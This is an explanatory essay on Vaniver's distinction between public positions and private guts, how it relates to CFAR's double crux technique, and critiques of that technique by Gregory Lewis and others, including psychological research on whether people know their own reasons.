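# Vaniver's "Public Positions and Private Guts" and the case for double crux

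## The two kinds of belief in Vaniver's post

*Public Positions and Private Guts* is a 2018 essay about how people hold beliefs and pass them on. Its author, who writes as Vaniver, published it on LessWrong, a discussion website about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Vaniver distinguishes public positions, which are beliefs a speaker can convey by step-by-step argument, from private guts, which are beliefs that grow out of experience, intuition and personal history. He uses this distinction to explain double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds.

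Vaniver has sometimes worked as an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making and teaches double crux. He credits the concept behind the essay to a talk by Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, but says the presentation is his own. In a five-minute online talk on June 21, 2020, he described a series of workshop talks by Salamon, prompted by people who talked as if they took AI safety seriously but didn't act that way.

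### Formal communication

The model begins with a theory of conversation from Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language. He describes a conversation as a definite set of speakers with a shared context, which is the facts they all take as given at that moment. When a speaker asserts something, they add it to the context, and everyone can then build on it.

Vaniver extends this to listeners who have not drawn every inference open to them. A perfect reasoner who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, would already believe B, so hearing it would add nothing. Real people often have not put the two together, so pointing out B counts as a contribution. A speaker may also add plain observations as long as they are unsurprising. Vaniver's example is that he was wearing brown socks while writing that part of the essay, which readers could not have deduced but would not object to. He calls talk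 under these rules "formal communication". He says he is not an expert in contemporary philosophy and does not know whether philosophers would find his extension familiar or controversial.

The listener should "beep" when a statement contradicts the context or the listener's own experience, or doesn't follow easily from what came before. The speaker then backs up. Sometimes the speaker fills in the missing steps, as a mathematician expands a proof where a reader got lost. In other cases the speaker narrows the claim, explaining that it applies only to certain cases and that the listener's counterexample isn't one of them.

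No single sentence in such a conversation should surprise anyone, but the conclusion can still be very surprising. In a long proof, for example, a reader who has accepted the earlier lines can easily accept the next one, yet the last line may be a theorem that the same reader would have rejected at the start. Vaniver wrote in 2020 that this process guarantees that a listener can trust the conclusion at least as much as the context that went in.

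That is true of strict deduction, but not of a chain that includes observations and plausible jumps, which Vaniver's rules allow. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, each 99 percent likely to be right, with independent errors. The probability that all twenty hold is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent. A listener who never had reason to beep would still face about an 18 percent chance that at least one step was wrong. So the more bizarre the conclusion of an informal argument, the more reason the listener has to recheck steps that looked fine individually.

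Formal communication is slow, but it gives people something they can check without trusting the speaker. Vaniver notes that scientists pass on most of their knowledge this way, and cites the motto *Nullius in verba*, "take nobody's word for it". Similarly, he says a plan can scale to a large organisation if many people can independently reconstruct it from its details.

The drawback of formal communication is that it excludes much of what a person believes. A speaker whose point rests on five complicated arguments must take the audience through each in turn before the point can enter the context. Answering a question after the talk, Vaniver added that formal communication also limits what a person can believe in the first place. He compared it to a relentless empiricism that permits belief only in things one has already seen happen, and so rules out predictions from theory.

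### Public positions and private guts

Vaniver's first kind of belief is the public position, which is whatever formal communication can recreate in another person's head. Formal communication is a channel, like a telephone or an instant messenger, and what a channel can carry depends on what it recreates at the other end. A telephone recreates sound and a messenger recreates text, so music goes down a telephone line well enough but hardly at all through a text messenger. These beliefs are "public" because people shape them for justification or presentation, and they are "positions" because they are defensible and legible, meaning that someone else can follow and check the reasoning.

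Vaniver illustrates the boundary between the two kinds of belief with his own dislike of the smell of oranges. He can tell a reader that he finds the smell highly unpleasant, and the reader will believe him, but no sequence of reasonable statements will make the reader dislike it too.

The dislike itself is a private gut. Vaniver uses "guts" to mean the historical causes of a belief, in this case some detail of his biochemistry, or the familiar gut feeling. They are "private" because they are often opaque or hard to put into words. He includes the "felt sense" from Focusing, a technique developed by the psychologist Eugene Gendlin in which a person tries out phrases against a bodily feeling until one fits. Other examples are knowing how to walk and English speakers' habit of putting adjectives in the right order without being able to state the rule.

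Vaniver infers that private guts serve to predict the world and bring about desirable states of it, because lizards probably have guts but probably have no public positions. He also gives the example of a neural network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network labels a picture a cat because a great deal of arithmetic on the brightness of pixels produced a higher cat-number than dog-number. He suggests that many people's sense of how an election will go is much like this. In 2020, Vaniver added that this happens because training rewards the network for getting the answer right, whether or not anyone can understand how it does so.

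The human example is a startup founder who strongly expects an idea to work but cannot prove it to anyone. Lots of little pieces fit together in the founder's mind, and if they were easy to lay out, the belief would be widespread and some mature business would already exist. Vaniver's argument explains why a correct founder might be unable to justify the plan, but it doesn't help an investor tell that founder from one who is equally sure and wrong, since neither can prove the idea will work.

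Unlike the founder, who has conviction but no argument, the PhD student has an airtight case for getting the doctorate and has worked through it with other people, yet is mysteriously uninterested in writing the dissertation. Vaniver suggests that the student may really be pursuing the doctorate because their family always respected education and leaving now would mean becoming a "quitter".

By Vaniver's definition, the family's respect for education is a private gut, since it actually caused the student to want the degree. Yet Vaniver agreed when the host, Ben Pace, summed up the example as a student with formal arguments and no private guts behind them. The student has guts in favour of *having* a doctorate but none in favour of doing the work. The example also separates two things that Vaniver's definition combines, the causes of a belief and its usefulness for anticipating the future.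 The two coincide in the image classifier because it was trained by being right or wrong about pictures. A family's regard for education may never have been tested that way, so it can completely explain a belief and still be poor evidence about whether this student should spend years on a thesis.

### Bringing the two into agreement

Vaniver describes much of CFAR's work as getting people who are already very good at formal argument to notice their guts. He borrows the image of a duck from Julia Galef, another of CFAR's founders. The duck's head points towards a PhD while its feet point somewhere else. He writes that the duck would do much better with its head and feet aligned, "regardless of which direction that is". For the student, this could mean writing the dissertation willingly or leaving without feeling disgraced.

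Vaniver claims that a process drawing on the knowledge in both head and feet leaves a person more knowledgeable and more functional than ignoring one of them would. This goes beyond alignment, which a person could reach by drilling their feelings to match a bad argument. He offers no measurements to support this and says that finding the right process is an ongoing project, but he gives two pointers. Guts seem highly trainable by experience, especially through carefully graduated exposure. Focusing and Internal Double Crux, a CFAR exercise for settling a conflict between two parts of oneself, seem to help people search for sentences that match a feeling they have not yet been able to express.

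Each kind of belief can lead to the other. Someone with a hunch can draw out the many small observations behind it and put together something they can articulate, and someone with an argument can come to feel its conclusion. When asked in 2020 for an example of the latter, Vaniver named the distinction between "near" and "far" thinking, which the economist Robin Hanson took from psychology. Knowing the distinction helps him notice when he thinks well of a place merely because he lives there, and then ask which factors should count.

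Vaniver's fullest illustration is Terence Tao's division of mathematical education into pre-rigorous, rigorous and post-rigorous stages. Beginners work from examples and loose intuition. Students then learn to prove things properly and to distrust whatever they cannot prove. Mature mathematicians return to intuition, but can turn it into proof when they need to. *Public Positions and Private Guts* describes both transitions in its own terms. In becoming rigorous, students learn to recognise formal communication as something distinct and to trust it over persuasion and opinion. To become post-rigorous, they must train their guts to match mathematical reality closely enough to suggest fruitful hypotheses.

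Vaniver contrasts such a mathematician with one variety of automatic theorem prover. The program starts from axioms and the negation of the theorem, then combines statements until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the theorem follows. Anyone can trace every statement it generates back to the axioms, but nearly all of those statements are useless because the search is unguided and relies on the computer's speed. The mathematician begins with a vague sense of what the proof will look like and sketches an argument that is wrong in its details but can be corrected. Vaniver suggests that the ability to produce correctable arguments may be more interesting than the ability to produce correct ones by generating everything and filtering.

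Vaniver sees the scientific method the same way. A hypothesis may come from induction, a lucky guess or a dream, but its origin no longer matters once experiments have confirmed it.

Both cases are favourable because the hunches can be tested. A mathematician can look for a proof or a counterexample, and often finds one soon, while a scientist can run an experiment. These tests train the gut, and they let other people use the results without sharing the intuition. The questions Vaniver raises at the end of the essay are harder to test. Someone deciding whether to take a treatment that might extend life could need a human lifetime to learn whether it works, and he thinks reasoning about existential risk is also hard to do without guts. People may most need their intuitions on questions like these, where they have had the least chance to correct them.

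### What the terms do not mean

A public position, as Vaniver defines it, can be sincere. A proof that its author fully believes is a public position, and Vaniver said in the talk, in roughly these words, that the two categories "are not mutually exclusive", so one belief can have both a checkable argument and a gut behind it. The student may sincerely believe the case for the degree. A new reader may still take the phrase to mean something like a politician's official line, with the real opinion kept for friends, and that misreading has some basis. Vaniver also spoke of beliefs that are merely the colour of his banners, held for display and with no bearing on what he expects to happen. An argument that people have polished for an audience can easily go with a belief of that sort.

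*Public Positions and Private Guts* also states explicitly that "private" does not mean concealed. A founder raising money, for example, would be delighted to transfer their whole conviction to an investor but has no way to do it.

In 2020, an audience member asked Vaniver how the pair relates to System 1 and System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's labels for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Vaniver was wary of misusing a technical term from psychology, but he saw a large overlap between the two distinctions with "some bits on the diagonals", which gives four combinations. He answered that both systems would be part of the private guts. People reason slowly and carefully about plenty of things without preparing that reasoning for others to inspect. Public positions also depend partly on quick intuition about what others already accept and which claims will get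 the speaker attacked.

| | Slow and deliberate | Fast and intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Public position** | Reasons worked out in order to defend a claim | A sense of the shared context and of what one will have to justify |
| **Private gut** | Careful thinking never shaped for justification | A gut feeling, such as dislike of a smell |

The difference between the rows lies in what the thinking is for. Speed has little to do with it.

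### Tyre's version and the quarrel over "private"

In 2022 Eli Tyre, who had worked at CFAR, drew a closely related distinction in *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs*. Stating a public belief means offering legible reasons and implying that any right-thinking person who examined the evidence would agree. Stating a private belief means reporting a conclusion reached on private or illegible grounds, without claiming that the listener should share it. His example is Circling, a group practice in which people attend to and talk about their experience of one another. Tyre thinks it builds real introspection skills, but he does not think the published case for it should persuade a sceptic.

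Vaniver sorts beliefs by whether argument can transmit them, while Tyre sorts them by what the speaker is asking of the listener and so arrives at rules of conduct. In his view, people may hold a belief on any basis they find compelling and live by it, but they must justify it once they want to influence what others do. For example, someone may decline polyamory on a bare intuition that it harms people, but should give reasons that others can criticise before proposing that a community discourage it. Tyre worries that people who feel obliged to defend every conclusion will stop following certain lines of thought, much as a diarist who expects readers becomes less candid.

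One commenter replied that the post lacked a category for beliefs that a person could defend perfectly well but would suffer for expressing. Another, apparently Duncan, built on this to object to the word "private". He thought the distinction was real and useful but the label was harmful. Some beliefs go unexplained because their holders have not yet done the work of stating them clearly, and others because the reasons are clear but the listener or society cannot tolerate them. He argued that if "private" became the standard term for the first kind, people would assume that anyone who keeps quiet has no rigorous argument. He later added that he could already see this confusion in the comments.

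Tyre restated the objection, Duncan accepted the restatement as fair, and Tyre said that the objection seemed right to him. He tentatively suggested "personal" as a replacement, but nobody settled on a new word. He preferred that people drop the label and say that they believe something and have not argued for it well enough for others to adopt it. In a later comment, evidently also his, the distinction becomes one between stances a speaker can take towards a belief, rather than between kinds of belief.

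Tyre's own post supports the objection more than he acknowledged. He treats what CFAR staff called a "cloak" as a special case of private belief. A cloak is an ambitious plan that its owner deliberately hides behind a true but incomplete description. Tyre guesses, for example, that Jeff Bezos had something far larger than an online bookstore in mind for Amazon in 1999. Such a plan might be entirely legible to the people who held it, so "private belief" already covered both reasons people cannot state and reasons they choose not to state.

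Vaniver's definitions avoid the confusion, but they have an odd consequence. An airtight argument that someone is too afraid ever to voice still counts as a public position, because formal communication could convey it.

Another commenter on Tyre's post objected to the permission to "agree to disagree". The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners cannot have different estimates if they start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's present estimates. For such reasoners, the fact that the other person believes something is strong evidence. The commenter granted that real people very rarely have conversations like this outside settings with quick, verifiable feedback. Still, a listener who has seen someone's hunches come true has reason to give weight to the next one, even without an argument for it, and Tyre's rule against demanding agreement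 allows this.

### Reception

LessWrong's moderators had by then featured Vaniver's essay on the site's curated list, and readers nominated it for the *2018 Review*, a vote held about a year later on the best posts of 2018. It finished outside the top fifteen of 75 posts. Only 59 of 430 eligible members voted, and two or three voters could move a post by about ten places. *10 posts I like in the 2018 Review*, a January 2020 list by someone who saw nearly everything submitted to the site, recommends the essay for showing how much of human life formal communication leaves out. Another reader, who was writing a series about the mind as a collection of agents, wrote that the essay's two terms made it feel legitimate to start from strong intuitions and take time to find the argument.

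## Why double crux looks for a person's own reasons

In double crux, two people who disagree search together for the argument behind an intuition. A crux is a claim that, if someone stopped believing it, would change their mind about the question in dispute. The technique is named after what the two people look for, a double crux, which is a claim that they disagree on and that is a crux for both of them.

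Duncan Sabien, then an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), wrote the standard account of double crux, which CFAR put on its website. CFAR paused its workshops in 2020 and has since revived them. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* lists double crux among the classes CFAR kept.

### The procedure

Suppose one person believes a statement A and another denies it. They look for a second statement B that meets three conditions:

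- They disagree about B as well. The person who believes A also believes B, and the other denies both.
- If the first person learned that B was false, they would give up A.
- If the second person learned that B was true, they would accept A.

Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check.

Finding B doesn't settle A, but it gets both people to agree on how A depends on B. The first person already thinks that A is true if B is true, and has now admitted that A would be false if B were false. The second already thinks that A is false if B is false, and has now admitted that B would be enough to establish A. They now disagree only about B. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien describes this agreement as the actual victory condition. The pair may go on to resolve the whole argument, but they don't have to.

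The procedure also covers people who differ only in their confidence. Suppose two people would both give A a 90 percent chance if they knew B was true and a 20 percent chance if they knew it was false. One gives B a 90 percent chance, and therefore gives A 83 percent. The other gives B 10 percent, and therefore gives A 27 percent. The 56-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about B, so evidence that settled B would close it.

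Sabien's running example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. The two people first make the question more precise. "Uniforms make students feel better about themselves" is a start, but he wants them to get closer to something an observer could count. Each then lists cruxes alone, to avoid anchoring on the other's thoughts, and they compare lists. If the supporter doesn't know why she likes uniforms, Sabien suggests that she describe the better world she expects them to bring about. She might conclude that uniforms blur class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Her partner thinks this is "optimistic bullshit", which is promising because they need a claim they disagree about.

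They still have to check that the claim matters to both of them. She asks herself whether she would stop supporting uniforms if class distinctions stayed just as sharp, and he asks himself whether he would accept uniforms if the distinctions faded. Sabien calls this stage "Resonate". Each person spends time imagining that B is true and then that it is false, and watches for hesitations they haven't voiced. If the claim is still too vague to test, they repeat the process and look for a C beneath B. In the handbook version, they end up agreeing that schools should have uniforms if and only if uniforms prevent bullying. They could then look up whether bullying falls in schools that adopt uniforms.

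The reasons a person gives for a belief may not be the ones it depends on. Sabien imagines supporting dress codes because they reduce distraction and weaken class divisions, and then seeing clear evidence that they do neither. He might change his mind, or he might discover that he had "other unstated reasons". In that case the two stated reasons were a public position, and his belief depended on the unstated ones.

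A reader of *Double Crux* on LessWrong objected to its school uniforms example. Sabien asks participants to be confident that a well-defined question has an objective answer, and the reader thought that "should" questions mostly don't have one. The reply was that the technique is meant to work "in the wild", under imperfect conditions. The example works as well as it does because the if-then statement includes the value judgement. Two people who agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying already agree that preventing bullying outweighs the drawbacks of uniforms. Without that agreement, bullying figures wouldn't be a crux for both of them.

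Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, doesn't think people should follow Sabien's steps in order. He writes in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that double cruxes usually turn up when someone checks whether a point their partner has just made is a crux for them too. Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* reduces the conversation to four moves, usually made by a facilitator:

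1. Confirm what the first person's point is.
2. Ask whether they would change their mind if it were false.
3. Ask whether the second person believes it.
4. Ask whether the second person would change their mind if they came to believe it.

In a real conversation each move can take fifteen minutes.

### What a crux has to justify

In *Public Positions and Private Guts*, Vaniver argues that a crux has to meet a lower standard than a statement in formal communication. The listener must be able to understand the crux from the shared context, but it only has to be justified in the speaker's own context, which includes experience the listener doesn't have.

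The test can be easier because the speaker is claiming less. Someone who says "my crux for X is Y" means that they would drop X if they stopped believing Y, not that the listener should believe X because of Y. The speaker has asserted "if not Y, then not X", which doesn't imply "if Y, then X". A listener could accept Y and still reject X without contradicting anything the speaker said.

This is also why a double crux needs both people's reasons. The partner has to say what would be enough to move them towards A. Neither person has to prove that B ought to convince everybody.

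Vaniver, for example, dislikes the smell of oranges. Suppose he objects to a fruit bowl in a shared office. He can't argue a colleague into sharing his dislike, but he can say that he would withdraw his objection if the smell didn't reach his desk. A colleague who thinks it doesn't can then check, even though they will still disagree about whether oranges smell bad.

Vaniver compares formal argument to a minimax game, in which a player prepares for the worst that any opponent could do. A speaker who wants to convince every possible listener has to answer objections that the actual listener would never raise. In double crux the speaker can skip these and address what one person thinks. In formal communication the speaker also keeps each step toward a chosen conclusion unsurprising, while in double crux both people direct the conversation and often look for surprises. Vaniver says he exposes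 his cruxes in case the other person disagrees with them, because that is the quickest way to change his own mind.

He adds that cruxes "respect the historical causes of beliefs". That holds best when the crux produced the belief, but a comment on Tyre's pattern post explains why it may not have. Someone might favour school uniforms because she learned that they reduce bullying. Or she might favour them because she was happy at a school that had them, and have picked up the claim about bullying later. The claim could be a crux in both cases. If it proved false, she would lose her reason for favouring uniforms in the first case, but in the second she would be confused, because what originally convinced her would remain. So finding a crux doesn't guarantee finding the gut behind the belief.

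### Debate and double crux

In the 2020 talk, also called *Public Positions and Private Guts*, Vaniver contrasted double crux with public debate. Debaters choose points that will persuade the audience or apply broadly. Two people doing double crux try to find out what one particular person cares about in the issue, which Vaniver said was worth pursuing even if only "two percent of the audience" cared about the same thing.

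Debaters also have a reason to hide their cruxes. Sabien points out that someone who wants to win may bury the true crux among eleven supporting points and hope that the opponent wastes time on the other ten. The opponent has to guess which point matters, and may spend ten minutes proving something that could never have changed the other person's mind. Each of them knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than the other does, so if they trust each other enough to say what would change their minds, neither has to guess.

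An audience makes it harder to find a person's own reasons. Replying to comments on his pattern post, Tyre noted that people speaking in public resist admitting that one claim is a crux for another, because a casual observer can mistake this for endorsing the claim. If a politician said "I'd drop this policy if crime were rising", journalists might soon report that the politician thinks crime is rising.

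Double crux works on one person's own reasons, so its results are hard to pass on. The conditionals that two people agree on may be irrelevant to a third person whose view rests on other reasons. Tyre thinks a "triple crux" isn't feasible. He recommends that two people work together first, and that one of them then talk to the third. He doubts that the method can coordinate more than about six people.

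### From a feeling to a testable claim

Several of Sabien's tips are meant to help people notice their guts. He suggests that they loosen their inner censors, since people suppress many small tastes and judgements for social reasons and then can't say why they hold a view. When people can't answer "why?", he has them imagine the future. He also recommends Focusing. In one example, Sabien says aloud that uniforms would cut bullying by fifty percent, pauses, and finds that he doesn't believe it. He is left with a vaguer idea about reducing overt bullying.

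Sabien's word "Resonate" is also the name of a step in Focusing. In instructions that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle adapted from Gendlin's manual, a person finds a word or image for a felt sense and then goes back and forth between the two until they fit. CFAR's handbook chapter on *Focusing* compares the felt sense to a detailed photograph and the phrase to a sketch, which leaves out most of the detail but can still be recognisably the right face. The chapter also warns that a phrase can express exactly what someone feels and still be false, which matters for double crux.

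The "Resonate" step also relies on what CFAR calls the inner simulator, a person's intuitive sense of what will happen next. According to another handbook chapter, *Murphyjitsu*, the simulator learns well from experience but often gives confident predictions about unfamiliar situations. Many people slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. Imagining a school with uniforms may therefore teach a lot to someone who has spent years in schools, but may only reveal a prejudice in someone who hasn't.

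Other instructions move the conversation back towards public positions. Participants define their terms, replace vague words with numbers, and talk about what someone could observe. The handbook retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. They turned out to mean chances ranging from 20 to 80 percent. Sabien also prefers a specific case to a general one. Two people can more easily discuss whether Steve ought to have greeted them by the elevator yesterday than whether he is sociable enough. Once the pair have agreed on a sentence, they write it down so that neither can quietly change it.

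Tyre's experience supports both points. He describes double cruxes as "almost always conversations between two people's system 1's", and says people needn't even trust the intuitions involved. For example, two people who know they aren't economists can start from opposite hunches about open borders. But he also attributes about 60 percent of the technique's power to being specific, and estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people state them concretely. These are his impressions as a facilitator, and he gives no data for them.

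Together, the instructions describe an attempt to turn private guts into public positions. Participants start with whatever actually moves them and work towards a sentence that both can understand and someone could test. In 2020, Ben Pace asked how people successfully turn guts into formal arguments, and Vaniver's answer was double crux.

### The PhD student in conversation

The following invented conversation shows how Tyre's four moves might work for Vaniver's reluctant PhD student. Lena thinks she should finish her doctorate, and her friend Omar thinks she should leave.

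Lena begins with her airtight argument that the research jobs she wants require the degree. Omar repeats this back to her and asks whether she would leave if those jobs turned out not to require it. She considers the question honestly and finds that she would stay, so the jobs aren't a crux, however good the argument. In a debate, Omar might have spent the evening using hiring statistics to dispute a claim that her choice to stay doesn't depend on.

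He asks her to picture the morning after she has quit. She feels a kind of dread and tries to describe it. "I'd have wasted four years" doesn't fit the feeling, but "my parents would think I was a quitter" does. She realises that she would quit if her parents wouldn't lose respect for her. Her worry about their respect wouldn't give anyone else a reason to value a doctorate, and she isn't claiming that it would.

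Omar doubts that Lena's parents would think less of her. But he knows how close she is to them, and he says that if they would, he'd want her to stay. That gives them a double crux. They still disagree about whether she should finish, but they agree that it depends on how her parents would take the news, and Lena can ask them.

The last step could easily have failed. Omar might have said that nobody should spend two more years on a dissertation to please their parents, whatever the parents think. Then a phone call home wouldn't resolve the disagreement, which would be about how much a family's opinion should count. Vaniver expects results like this. He writes that double crux can produce a crisp tree of logical deductions when people disagree about facts, but that it "often instead exposes conflicting intuitions or interpretations". Lena would at least know what reason she had been defending,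 and she could ask herself whether it was a good one.

Vaniver thinks people can act together without putting everything into words. He observes that small startup teams often do better when members trust one another's guts instead of demanding elaborate proofs. He also says Circling may help people get better at understanding what others feel. In a later essay, *Circling as Cousin to Rationality*, he describes it as "multiplayer meditation".

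## Objections to double crux and the replies

Gregory Lewis's *Contra double crux* (2017) is the fullest critique of double crux. It appeared a year before Vaniver's essay, so it addresses Sabien's account of the technique. Lewis argued that people who have thought carefully about a contested question rarely hold their view because of one claim. They weigh many considerations, each of which makes a belief somewhat more or less likely, so losing any one of them may change their overall view very little.

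Lewis's examples include whether God exists and whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax. He doubts that God exists partly because of the argument from evil, which holds that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering. He expects he would stay fairly sceptical even if someone refuted that argument, and a believer who came to accept the argument might well go on believing for other reasons.

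If few people have a crux on such questions, even fewer pairs will share one. Suppose two people each have a crux on one contested question in five, independently of each other. Both will have a crux on only one question in twenty-five, and the two cruxes would still have to be the same claim. Lewis also pointed out that a crux for one person may not be a crux for the other. He had bet Carl Shulman that MIRI, an AI safety research institute, was not doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but he thought Shulman could lose and still reasonably keep a favourable view of MIRI.

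Lewis and Vaniver agree about much of what causes disagreement. Lewis suspects that people often share most of their information but still disagree because of a mixture of experiences, intuitions and other "private" evidence, which is close to what Vaniver later called private guts. They differ over whether one sentence can represent that mixture. Vaniver's own example of the startup founder makes this look difficult, because someone whose confidence comes from many small pieces of evidence may have no crux to offer.

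### What Lewis would do instead

Lewis preferred a method he had watched very good philosophers use:

1. Two people notice that their credences in a claim, meaning their degrees of confidence expressed as probabilities, are far apart.
2. Each offers the considerations that move them most.
3. They rank these by how much their credences depend on each one, how far they disagree about it, and how likely either of them is to budge.
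4. They discuss the considerations in that order, and move on when the next one looks more productive.

Neither person has to find a decisive claim, and the two can work on different considerations. They can also set aside a real double crux. A utilitarian and a deontologist may both know that their disagreement about euthanasia comes from their moral theories, but neither expects to give up a moral theory in one conversation, so they discuss a question on which they are more likely to change their minds. They stop talking when they would learn more from reading.

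A commenter on Sabien's handbook chapter described discussing a technical matter with several people who practised double crux. They kept searching their own beliefs for a crux when they could have consulted a textbook. The commenter compared the discussion to judging a surgeon's cuts without any medical training.

Sabien thought these four steps overlapped with double crux by about 85 percent. Lewis put the overlap at 25 percent, because only the first step matched. He thought the distinctive part of double crux was the search for a claim that would change someone's mind on its own, and his method does not include that search.

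### The crux rule

Lewis stated the objection formally in the comments under his essay. If C is a crux for B, he argued, then not-C implies not-B, so B implies C. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so nobody should be more confident in a belief than in its crux.

Suppose someone's crux for "raising taxes is bad" is "raising taxes would cause a recession". They are 90 percent confident that raising taxes is bad, but only 60 percent confident that it would cause a recession. They therefore see a 40 percent chance of no recession, in which case they wouldn't think raising taxes was bad. Lewis concluded that their confidence that raising taxes is bad should be at most 60 percent.

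Lewis wanted to use the rule as a test, in which researchers could ask people who know the technique for some of their beliefs, the cruxes for those beliefs, and their credence in each. He offered 5-to-1 odds that more than a quarter of the answers would break the rule. He thought that result would show that people were finding strong considerations and calling them cruxes. Considerations don't have to obey the rule, because several of them together can justify more confidence in a belief than we should have in any one of them.

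The derivation has a gap, however. "If I stopped believing C, I would stop believing B" describes how a person would react, but Lewis treats it as meaning that B can't be true without C. Some numbers that are not his show the difference. Suppose someone gives C a 60 percent chance, and would give B 95 percent if C were true and 30 percent if it were false. Their credence in B is then:

P(B) = (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69

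They are more confident in B than in C, which breaks Lewis's rule. But if they learned that C was false, their confidence in B would drop from 69 percent to 30 percent and they would no longer believe it, so C is a crux for them in the ordinary sense. The rule is exact only when B is impossible without C.

Lewis's own example still fails after this correction, because the recession is not the person's crux. Even if they were certain that raising taxes would be bad in a recession, that case would contribute only 60 of the 90 percentage points in their confidence. The other 30 would have to come from the 40 percent chance of no recession, so they would still be 75 percent confident that raising taxes was bad after learning that there would be no recession. If they were less than certain about the recession case, that figure would be higher.

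A looser rule gives the right answer in both cases. If losing C would take someone below 50 percent on B, then their credence in B must be below the midpoint between their credence in C and 100 percent. When C is at 60 percent, the limit for B is 80 percent, so 69 percent passes and 90 percent fails. Some of the answers Lewis was counting on to win his bet could fall between the two limits, and those wouldn't show that anyone had mistaken a consideration for a crux. It would be fairer to ask people directly how confident they would be in B if C turned out to be false.

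Lewis's complaint about the 50 percent line remains. Someone who goes from certainty to 51 percent has moved much further than someone who goes from 51 to 49, but only the second has switched sides. Dan, a CFAR staff member, answered that being a crux is a matter of degree. Lewis thought that if any shift in credence counts as changing one's mind, every consideration becomes a crux.

### Hidden assumptions and idle reasons

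Vaniver took part in the same discussion, a year before he published his essay. He argued that the ideal crux "degrades gracefully". If he has twelve reasons for thinking a group should order pizza, none of them decisive, he can still pick the one that would most change the odds if it were false. He also thought looking for cruxes stops people from reasoning like lawyers, who look for facts that fit their case. Someone looking for a crux asks what their view rules out, such as the pizza place being closed.

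Lewis replied that choosing the most influential reason wasn't double crux, since that reason needn't be a crux and the other person needn't share it. He was right about the definition, since none of the twelve reasons for pizza would count as a crux by the one Vaniver later gave in *Public Positions and Private Guts*. In his earlier reply, Vaniver was defending something very like Lewis's third step.

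Tyre agreed with much of the critique but disputed how rare cruxes are. He has many reasons to believe that gravity accelerates falling objects at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and the experiments he did at school. If he discovered he was on the Moon, those reasons would all stop mattering at once, even though nobody had refuted any of them. He thinks many stubborn disagreements similarly arise because each person assumes a different context and neither thinks to mention it.

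In a partly fictionalised example of Tyre's, someone accepts all the evidence about the damage that global warming will do but still sees no point in cutting emissions. They expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) could help, so more evidence of damage would never have changed their mind.

Tyre's argument shows that a person with a long list of reasons can still have a crux, because the reasons may all depend on one assumption. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Tyre admitted that he might see such cases everywhere because he looks for them.

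He and Lewis were also thinking of different kinds of disagreement. Tyre considers double crux best suited to people with similar goals who are deciding what to do, and Dan's examples included two housemates who disagree about having music at a dinner party. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* (2024), which introduced a chatbot that facilitates these conversations, suggests using the bot to choose a venue for an event. It advises against using it for personal ethics or highly abstract topics, which would exclude the existence of God.

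Tyre's later writing did more to account for beliefs that rest on several reasons. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* (Tyre, 2020) distinguishes the usual single-claim crux from conjunctive and disjunctive cruxes, which combine several claims. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he describes sometimes using another method, listing all the key considerations on paper and taking them one at a time. This needs a firm facilitator, because people jump between considerations unless they trust that someone has recorded their other concerns. Lewis recommended a similar method, but without the paper or the facilitator.

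Sabien replied that most people, most of the time, don't form beliefs by carefully weighing many pieces of evidence. They believe something mainly because of one claim and add the others later as justifications, because a list of twenty reasons impresses people more than a single reason does. He compared this to an accusation against someone with a perfect alibi, where the circumstantial details keep people suspicious even though the alibi has made those details irrelevant. If he is right, much of what Lewis counts as support for a belief is a public position that the believer built afterwards. Sabien accepted that careful reasoners, whose beliefs do have many supports, would get less out of double crux than the average workshop participant.

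Lewis further objected that if good reasoners seldom have cruxes, finding one is a sign of having given a single claim too much weight. Two people who find a double crux may both have made this mistake, and settling the claim will then make them more confident in a badly supported belief. He would have them ask experts whether the question really depends on that claim. This is a good reason not to stop once the pair agree on a crux, but a weaker reason not to look for one. Someone whose opinion depends on one shaky claim is better off knowing that, whether they go on to check the claim or the weight they gave it.

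### Whether people know their own cruxes

Sabien's reply also raises a problem for his own technique, which relies on people knowing the structure of their own beliefs. If people can collect justifications without noticing that their beliefs don't depend on them, they can also name something as a crux when their belief doesn't depend on it.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for doubting that people know what caused their own judgments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all said no when asked whether it could have had an effect. Finding a crux requires answering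 much the same kind of question, whether you would think differently if something else were different. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining themselves often rely on general ideas about why anyone would prefer something, not on direct knowledge of what caused their own preference.

The stockings were a hard case because the pairs were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer one. Later experiments used real preferences. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many then explained a choice they hadn't made.

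Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had decided. With that help, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps, compared with about 20 percent in Johansson's study. This is encouraging for double crux, because a good facilitator also slows people down and gets them to describe what is on their minds. But noticing that a photograph is the wrong one is easier than knowing why you preferred the other, and predicting what would change your mind about open borders is probably harder still.

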